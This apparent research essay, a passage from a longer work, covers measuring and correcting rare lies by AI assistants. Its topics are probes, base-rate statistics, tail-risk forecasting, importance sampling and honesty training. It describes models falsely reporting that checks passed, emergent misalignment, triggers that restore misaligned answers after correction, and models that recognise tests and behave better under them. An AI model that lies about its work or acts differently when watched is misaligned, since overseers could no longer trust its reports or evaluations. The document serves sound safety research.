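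The experiment compared training probes on all available honest answers (340 for MASK) with training them on a balanced set with only as many honest answers as lies. The table shows how much the full set improved the average results of the five best probes. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer, and recall is the share of lies the probe catches when it flags 1% of honest answers.

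| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (MASK) | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce, but the advantage did not carry over clearly to a new kind of spam.

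Simple statistics predict much of this pattern. A probe that compares the average activations of lies and honest answers has a noise variance proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of lies and honest answers. With 5 of each, this is 0.40. With 5 lies and 340 honest answers, it is 0.20. With 100 lies, the extra honest answers still help, but they reduce it only from 0.020 to 0.013. However many honest answers the trainer adds, the variance can fall at most by half, the same gain as doubling a balanced set.

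Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write extra spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped their best probes about as much as doubling the real ones, while a tenfold or twentyfold increase did worse. They did not test this on lies.

Recall measured at a 1% false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how well a probe would work on a model that lies once in 1,000 answers, because even with 90% recall, only 8% of the answers it flagged would be lies. The MASK results show that a probe can learn something about honesty from a few lies, but not that it is reliable enough to label training data for a model like B.

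### Why studies disagree about balancing

Chu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a fine-tuned safety filter. They trained one version on a natural mix of 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe, and another on a balanced set of 2,336. By these figures, both sets had about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the balanced set had almost 14,000 fewer safe ones. The version trained on the natural mix had higher precision (99.2% against 96.2%) but caught slightly fewer unsafe prompts (94.0% against 96.2%).

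The test had only 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe. The difference in precision therefore comes from about one false alarm instead of five, and the difference in recall from about eight missed unsafe prompts instead of five. If only one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would give precisions of about 33% and 9%. One false alarm among 532 safe prompts could also occur with a true false-alarm rate of around 1%, so even the 33% is uncertain.

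Kim and colleagues trained a filter on fixed numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, but varied the proportions written in standard American English and five other dialects. With up to 99% standard English, the filter's false-alarm rates on the other dialects differed from its rate on standard English by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. At 99.5%, the average gap was 5.2 points. Drawing equal numbers from every combination of dialect and label reduced it to 3.0, but the results varied so much between the ten training runs that this improvement is uncertain.

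At 99.5%, the training set probably had only about 20 prompts in the other five dialects combined. A training set 100 times larger with the same mix would have about 2,000, so the number of examples may matter more than the percentage.

*Unsupervised elicitation* looks for truth in a model's activations without labels, so trainers don't know which examples are which and cannot balance the data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested methods for separating malicious command sequences from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training set was safe, no method that learned from that set had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on a separate, labelled set of easy number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

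The main unsupervised method looks for a direction in the activations that separates each statement from its opposite. It first subtracts the average "yes" activation from the "yes" versions and the average "no" activation from the "no" versions, to remove differences caused only by those words. If nearly every example has the same correct answer, this step can also remove the signal for truth. But on mathematics problems, the method worked about as well with only incorrect solutions as with a balanced mix, though much worse with only correct ones. An honesty dataset made up almost entirely of honest answers resembles the correct-only case.

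The studies disagree because they balance their data in different ways. Tyagi and Heimersheim, like Chu and colleagues, discarded common examples, which loses information about what normal answers look like. Kim and colleagues gave rare contexts a larger share of each batch, which can help when the model has been trained on only a few examples from them. A trainer building an honesty grader should therefore keep all the honest answers and include enough honest and dishonest answers in each context.

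A trainer can keep all the honest answers and still weight the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained linear probes on every negative while giving both classes equal total weight in the loss. But a detector trained with equal total weights, or on equal numbers of lies and honest answers, gives probabilities as if half of all answers were lies. Suppose such a detector is well calibrated for that even mix and gives an answer a 99% chance of being a lie, which is odds of 99 to 1. If the true rate of lies is 1 in 1,000, the trainer has to divide these odds by 999, which leaves a probability of about 9%. This reverses the logit adjustment used after training, and it works here because the detector has two classes with known frequencies.

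### Lie rates for each context

For a policy, the closest equivalent of balanced accuracy is a separate lie rate for each context. Model A's overall lie rate is 0.09%, but its rates in the two contexts are 90% and zero, which average 45%. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem in their filter. After training on standard English alone, it averaged 95% accuracy but reached only 68% on the worst combination of dialect and label.

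A random sample of 3,000 prompts would contain about three skipped-check prompts, so a tester should instead set the number of prompts for each context. This makes no difference for model B.

A context also has to be broader than a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to trick the model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand in the worst rewording. If lies are as sensitive to wording, we can infer little about other versions of "did the tests pass?" from a rate measured on one.

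### No lies in 3,000 answers

If a tester samples $n$ answers and finds no lies, the result still puts an upper limit on the lie rate. The largest rate that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is approximately

$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester finds no lies in 3,000 answers, the lie rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 answers without a lie. Models A and B, with lie rates of 0.09%, would each pass a test of 3,000 answers about 7% of the time.

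The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. If the tester spreads the 3,000 answers evenly over 30 contexts, each context gets 100, and finding no lies shows only that the lie rate in each context is probably below 3%.

The calculation also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 90% of lies, 3,000 answers without a flag give a bound of 0.11%, barely above the 0.1% for a perfect grader. False alarms matter more. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would flag about 30 out of 3,000 even if the model never lied, and someone would have to check each one by hand.

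A tester could instead subtract the expected false alarms from the count. At a lie rate of 0.1%, the grader would flag about 33 answers instead of 30, but the count varies by about 6 from sample to sample. The tester would need about 54,000 answers for the difference to be twice the random variation, and would have to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

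Sampling answers directly works only for lie rates that the test is large enough to reveal. Jones and colleagues looked for a way to predict what would happen over many more prompts than the tester had tried. They estimate the elicitation probability $p$ for each test prompt and convert it to a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls linearly with $\psi$ once $\psi$ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

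For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\log p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts lowers $-\log p$ by a quarter of its current value. The forecast is then 0.56% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

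Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% did. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast that fitted a curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the worst prompt's probability was 5 percentage points on that task.

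Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model can compute. Since a lie has no fixed wording, a tester would have to estimate its probability by sampling answers. A smaller experiment estimated probabilities by sampling, with 10,000 prompts and usually 100 answers to each. Its forecasts of whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

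Forecasting suits a model whose lie rate varies gradually from prompt to prompt, because it extrapolates from a gradual rise towards the worst prompts in the test. Model A has no such rise, because each prompt produces lies either 90% of the time or never. A test with 500 random prompts has a 61% chance of containing no skipped-check prompt, in which case every elicitation probability is zero and there is nothing to extrapolate. With model B, the forecast is correct but trivial, because every prompt is equally likely to produce a lie.

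The forecast also assumes that test prompts and prompts after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for different kinds of prompts. Their largest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000. Users who come to rely on an assistant for longer tasks might give it more opportunities to skip a check than the test prompts did.

### Counting lies by importance sampling

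To forecast, a tester needs elicitation probabilities that may be far too small to measure with 100 answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues estimate these by sampling from a proposal model $q$ that misbehaves more often:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model under test, $y_i$ is one of $k$ answers from the proposal model, and $h$ is 1 if the grader flags the answer and 0 otherwise. The weights are used to estimate the probability that $\pi$ gives a flagged answer, whereas hard-example mining uses similar weights to choose training examples.

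Suppose a model lies in 0.01% of its answers to a prompt, and the proposal model tells the same lies in the same proportions but in half of its answers. Each sampled lie then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the proposal model are lies, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would find no lies about 95% of the time.

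Angell and colleagues build the proposal model by steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. The vector is the average activation on unsafe examples minus the average on safe ones. To keep the proposal model's answers closer to the original's, they can also blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's or switch back to the original model partway through an answer. They choose the settings on a sample of prompts and use them for the rest.

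On 313 harmful requests, the estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy. Angell and colleagues also tested two models on 20 leading prompts for each of two other behaviours, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two. Sycophancy is the closest of these behaviours to dishonesty, though a sycophantic answer is not always a lie.

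The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and left out prompts where these samples contained no harmful answers. At a true rate of 0.01%, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average. Ten harmful answers, a rate of 0.1%, are compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also showed that their estimates could predict the worst case on new prompts, but they split rewordings of the same requests at random between the evaluation set and the new prompts, so many of the "new" prompts reworded requests in the evaluation set.

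Importance sampling can also miss lies without warning. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every answer the original model can. But suppose half of the original model's lies are false claims about skipped tests and half are invented citations, and the proposal model almost never invents a citation. In most runs, the estimate would be about half the true rate, and the results would look stable. This is a real concern because Xun and colleagues found that steering can produce very unnatural samples.

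The grader's false alarms are an even larger problem, because the formula estimates how often the grader flags the original model's answers, not how often those answers are lies. The grader from the base-rate example flags 1.089% of answers, although only 0.1% are lies. More samples would only bring the estimate closer to 1.089%, so a better sampling method can't replace a better grader.

### Extrapolating from a less honest model

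Pernice and Aranguri take a related approach to harmful requests, using a version of the model with its tendency to refuse removed. For each token they blend the scores of the two models:

$$z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{modified}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{original}}$$

The method is to measure how often the blended model complies at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance is reasonably common, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$, the original model.

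The one-prompt model shows why this can work. If the modified model lies 90% of the time and the original lies 0.01% of the time, their scores are 2.2 and −9.2. The blended model then lies 2.9% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.95% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$. A few thousand answers are enough to measure these two rates. Extending a straight line through their logarithms gives 0.011% for the original model, close to the true 0.01%. The line is almost exact because $\log p$ is nearly equal to $z$ when lies are rare. Real answers contain many tokens, so for them the straight line is only an empirical pattern, as Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge.

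They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using prompts that had drawn no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The task was to identify the prompts that would draw at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. However, this test measures how well a method ranks prompts, and a method can rank them correctly while misjudging every rate by the same factor.

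For lies, a tester would need a less honest version of the model that tells the same kinds of lies as the original. Abliteration works for harmful requests because it removes only refusal, but none of these studies has shown that a similar change exists for honesty.

### When the tester can only send prompts

Steering and blending require access to the model's internals or token scores. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, which needs only prompts and answers. RareTrap generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and searches near them for prompts with worse results. It estimates the probability of reaching the target by multiplying the shares of prompts that pass each stage. If 10% pass at each of three stages, the estimate is 0.1%.

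The method needs a score that rises gradually. Eshra and colleagues measured how long or repetitive an answer was, which provides many intermediate thresholds. A grader that outputs only "lie" or "not a lie" provides none, but one that gives half-truths intermediate scores might provide a few.

RareTrap also uses greedy decoding, so it could find prompts like model A's but would report a rate of zero for model B. RareTrap's probabilities are for artificially generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

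## Whether correcting some rare cases corrects others

A trainer can correct only the lies that someone finds. An assistant that learns to admit it skipped a unit test may still claim to have read a file it never opened. Work on long-tailed data gives reasons to expect such corrections to affect only similar cases, while work on language models suggests that narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly. The calculations about lies below are derivations, not published results.

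### Why examples seen once need memorising

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the best possible learner on long-tailed data has to memorise examples it has seen only once. He describes each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle, and assumes that a learner can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen at least one member.

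Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs. On average, 40% come from common subpopulations, 50% from 500 unusual ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and 10% from 100,000 oddities, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. About 184 of the unusual subpopulations and 100 of the oddities will appear exactly once. Memorising the labels of those 184 photographs prepares the learner for 18.4% of future photographs, while memorising the 100 oddities prepares it for only 0.01%. But the learner can't tell from a single photograph how common its subpopulation is, so its best strategy is to memorise all of these roughly 284 photographs.

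Feldman defines memorisation by what happens when an example is missing from the training set:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A(S)$ is the result of training on dataset $S$, and $S \setminus i$ is the same dataset without example $i$. A value near 1 means the network gets the label right only if it was trained on that example.

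He proved a lower bound on how much a learner's error increases if it doesn't fit such examples. With 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$) and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. In a ten-class problem, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

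The argument applies only where the other examples don't reveal the missing label, because otherwise the learner can work out the label without memorising it.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on three image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the training data, then compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training image raised the accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those appeared in only one pair.

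When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. A large drop was expected, because they had chosen the pairs for their strong influence. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the 888 images accounted for nearly all of that drop, so the memorised images helped with test images very similar to them and hardly any others.

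The other 91% of test images did not depend this strongly on any one memorised image, and on MNIST, where digits of one class look much alike, there were only 35 such pairs. Memorisation matters when a class contains many distinct varieties. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, reports that studies of language tasks also support the theory, but that it is unclear whether the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of what was in its training data.

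### Rare groups that fail on new members

Networks can also fit every training example from a rare group and still fail on new ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using datasets in which a shortcut usually works. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men appear in 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

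With ordinary training, the networks correctly labelled at least 99.9% of the training examples even in their worst group. On new examples, worst-group accuracy was between 41% and 66%, although average accuracy was between 82% and 97%.

Sagawa and colleagues then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\bigl[\ell(\theta; x, y)\bigr]$$

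where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. By itself this did little on two of the three datasets, since a network that fits every example perfectly already has almost no loss in its worst group. It worked much better with stronger regularization, meaning either a large L2 penalty or early stopping, both of which keep the network from fitting the data perfectly. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the worst group. A dash means that the table in the paper has no entry.

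| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard regularization | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard regularization | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

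Regularization without the worst-group objective (group DRO) lowered accuracy on the rare image groups, because a network that can't fit every example stops fitting the rare ones first. Early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 79 points over ordinary training with early stopping, and average accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. A strong L2 penalty didn't help the language model on MultiNLI.

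Honesty training could fail in the same way. Suppose all the lies about skipped checks that a trainer has caught come from Python projects with short logs. The model could learn to admit a skipped check whenever it sees a short Python log, answer every training prompt honestly, and still lie about skipped checks in spreadsheets. The trainer would notice only by testing on skipped checks from tasks absent from the training data. Post-training usually stops early, but early stopping helped here only when the trainer also put extra weight on the worst group. A trainer can do that for model A but not for model B, which has no group to weight.

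### The singleton bound

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that directly links rare data to false statements. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random independently of every other question, so knowing one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training data contain only correct answers and "I don't know".

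The singleton rate, $s$, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. It builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing will be entirely new. With a probability of at least 99%, any base model (a model fresh from pretraining) makes errors at a rate of at least

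$$s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training data each give, in total, to the answers that the model considers likely.

Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, the model is calibrated and the number of training examples $N$ is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18%. With a million examples the bound drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it becomes negative, so it places no limit on the error rate for a small fine-tuning set. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to the bound when $N$ is large.

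Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the bound. In other experiments, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%, because it made the models overconfident about facts they had learned well.

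The theorem concerns errors, which need not be lies. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, giving the wrong date isn't a lie, because the model has no evidence of the right one. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for calibrated base models, since a model can always answer "I don't know". Post-training often discourages that answer, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. They suggest telling the model that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which makes guessing worthwhile only if its confidence exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points. This could reduce dishonesty as well as errors, because a model that guesses confidently when it is unsure implies that it knows the answer.

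Lies might behave differently because the independence assumption may not hold for them. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's, but the honest answers to "did you run the tests?" and "did you read the file?" follow the same rule, which is to report what happened. The model already has the facts in both cases. In Feldman's terms, honest answers in common situations may reveal the right answer in a rare one, in which case the model doesn't need to memorise it.

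### How many lies would come from new situations?

A trainer can also use Turing's estimator to estimate what share of the model's lies can be removed only if corrections transfer to new situations. Suppose the trainer samples answers at random, catches 200 lies and sorts them by situation, and 60 of the situations occur only once. Then about 60/200, or 30%, of the model's future lies will come from situations that are not in the collection. If every correction worked perfectly in its own situation and nowhere else, training would reduce the lie rate to about 30% of its old value. A fall to 5% of the old value would be evidence that the corrections had carried over to situations outside the collection.

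Sorting cases into subpopulations is the weak point. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on the representation the learning algorithm uses and need not match human categories. A network could represent what a person considers one situation, such as "the assistant skipped a check", as dozens of different situations, or group together situations that a person would separate.

Reducing Model B's lying rate depends entirely on corrections carrying over to other prompts. The model lies on ordinary prompts, which rarely repeat, so nearly every caught lie would be a singleton and the estimate would be close to 100%. If corrections did not carry over, correcting a thousand lies would leave the overall rate at about 0.09%.

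### Narrow training that changes broad traits

The main evidence for wide transfer comes from training that made models worse. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also lied about factual questions, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. An image network that memorises one photograph of a bee gets better at very similar photographs, whereas this model changed its answers on subjects its training data never mentioned.

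Other experiments suggest that honesty has a shared representation inside the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty vector, computed from the original model's activations, to those of the fine-tuned model raised the score to 79.4% with one steering method and 74.6% with another, both above the original. So the direction for honesty had survived the fine-tuning. Steering only partly reversed the broader misalignment, reducing misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%. Because steering changes activations while the model runs, these results don't show that training on a few honest examples would have the same effect.

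Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts overlapped moderately or strongly, but the resulting misalignment varied a lot from question to question.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that, in dilemmas where honesty had a downside, models were honest more often when they reasoned before answering, and more so when they reasoned for longer. It proposes that this is because deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of the space of possible answers than honest ones do. If so, a modest general push towards honesty could correct many different lies.

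Direct evidence about training for honesty is thinner. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied agents that had an incentive to deceive but were not instructed to. Supervised fine-tuning on answers selected for honesty significantly reduced their deception. Training on answers selected for deception made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent, so counting lies would not have revealed the change. The training experiments covered only a few open models and a modest number of conversations.

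### Inoculation prompting

Trainers can influence how far a model generalises from its training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model that it always speaks Spanish. When tested without that prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

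Tan and colleagues trained models on three narrow datasets that cause emergent misalignment, using the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but almost all of the broad misalignment disappeared. A similar-sounding prompt that didn't describe the bad behaviour didn't have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt describing the behaviour makes the training answers less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure on it to change its behaviour broadly.

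If so, honesty training could fail to spread when the system prompt already says "always admit skipped checks". The prompt makes an honest admission unsurprising, so the model has little reason to become honest without it. A trainer who wants the correction to spread should probably leave such instructions out of most examples, though the study included no test of this.

### Corrections that leave a trigger behind

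*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct warning that correcting some cases may not correct others. The researchers tested ways of reducing emergent misalignment, and each made a model look well behaved on the usual eight open-ended questions. But misaligned answers came back when they made the prompts resemble the bad training data, by rewording the questions or adding a system prompt.

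| Model and training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | "fishing trip" instead of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | request to answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | request to answer as a Python string | near zero | 0.41% |
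| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | statement that the answer is for a class | near zero | 7.1% |

The third row is the closest to a developer correcting a bad model afterwards. The additional training reduced misalignment far more on ordinary questions than on those with the cue, where the rate was ten times higher. That ratio is imprecise because the test used 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers, all from two of the questions.

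The same row is also evidence of transfer. The 10,000 chats were general requests for help, yet they left very little misalignment even on coding-style prompts. For comparison, the model in the second row gave misaligned answers to 25% of such prompts, although it came from a different experiment. Similarly, He and colleagues used general safety data to suppress the broad misbehaviour of a model they had trained on insecure code.

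Inoculation prompts can themselves become triggers for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt, then tested it under harmless prompts. The inoculated model gave misaligned answers even when the system prompt described it as truth-seeking or honest, which the original model never did.

One of the datasets consists of lies. It pairs trivia questions with confident, obviously wrong answers, under a system prompt that asks for wrong answers to trivia and truthful answers to everything else. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. After training on its own answers, it gave none under prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning. Training on a model's own outputs,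 as policy-gradient training does, therefore reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1. It did the same in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. The test counted misaligned answers to open-ended questions, so it doesn't show how often the models lied.

These interventions turned a model that misbehaved widely into one like model A. A trainer could reduce this risk by drawing honest examples from many formats and topics, so that no single cue predicts when honesty is required.

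### Length and other accidental cues

Even a simple feature such as length can produce an apparent change of character. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The correction initially seemed very effective, since about 40 safe examples restored the model's safe behavior and further training on risky advice no longer corrupted it.

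Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. These experiments cast doubt on claims that a few dozen good examples can permanently fix a model. But they used a single model and mostly one dataset, so they don't disprove emergent misalignment, which the team reproduced.

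Honesty data would have the same flaw by default, because an admission such as "I didn't run the integration tests because the server was down" is longer than a false report such as "All tests passed". A model trained on such pairs could learn to write longer answers, and a tester who saw fewer short false reports might mistake this for honesty. The trainer should therefore match the lengths, or include some short admissions and some long, true reports of success.

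### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In anti-scheming work published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, trained models against covert behaviour and checked the results in unfamiliar settings. Some failures remained, and the models sometimes noticed that they were being tested. A lower rate of covert behaviour could therefore mean that a model had become more honest or that it had become better at recognising tests.

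Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never lies on those, but lies on 1% of all other prompts. The test would show a lie rate of 0.1%, while users, whose prompts rarely look like tests, would see close to 1%. If training then made the model recognise 99% of test prompts, the measured rate would fall to 0.01% without any change in what users see. Testing in unfamiliar settings doesn't solve this, since they may still look artificial. Prompts taken from real use are harder to recognise as tests.

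### Which view fits better?

The evidence seems to suggest that correcting some rare dishonest outputs corrects some others, but not all. Feldman's theory and Sagawa and colleagues' experiments show that a learner can fit rare cases one by one, but they involve labels that the network can't work out from other examples, or shortcuts that usually give the right answer. Honest reporting follows one rule, and language models seem to represent it in a way that many prompts share, so a correction is unlikely to affect only the cases used in training.

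However, the clearest cases of broad change come from training that makes models worse, and Dubiński and colleagues found that corrections worked less well on prompts similar to the original bad data. Rare lies are most likely to survive on those prompts. Neither line of research has measured how correcting one kind of lie affects a model's other lies, so the size of the transfer is unknown.

In the one-prompt model, training lowers the score $z$, and part of that change may transfer to cases outside the training data. Partial transfer would matter differently for models A and B. In the table, training is assumed to reduce the lie rate from 90% to 1% on model A's trained situations, and from 0.09% to 0.001% on model B's trained prompts.

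| Fraction of the change in $z$ that carries over | Model A, untrained situations | Model B, untrained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.09% |
| 25% | 62% | 0.029% |
| 50% | 23% | 0.0095% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 0.0016% |

If half the change carries over, model B would lie about a tenth as often on new prompts, which would be a success. But model A would still lie in nearly a quarter of its answers in any situation it wasn't trained on where it used to lie 90% of the time.

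### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could start with a model that lies in, say, 20 known situations of roughly equal frequency, and measure the lie rate in each by sampling many answers to each prompt. They would then train the model on only five of the situations, picked at random, and measure again on three sets of prompts: new prompts from the five trained situations, prompts from the 15 untrained ones, and untrained prompts reworded to resemble the training data.

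If corrections don't spread to other situations, the 15 untrained situations will keep their old lie rates and about 75% of the lies will remain. If the model also keeps lying on new prompts from the five trained situations, it has failed in the way Sagawa and colleagues describe. If honesty is a trait shared across situations, lies will become rarer in all 20, and training on ten situations instead of five will add little. If the correction depends on a cue in the wording, rewording the prompts will change the lie rate even though the situation is the same.

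The experiment also needs a control model trained on true reports that match the honest admissions in format and length but correct no lies. Any improvement that the control shares would come from style. The researcher should count false confessions too, because a model that denies everything would pass all three tests.
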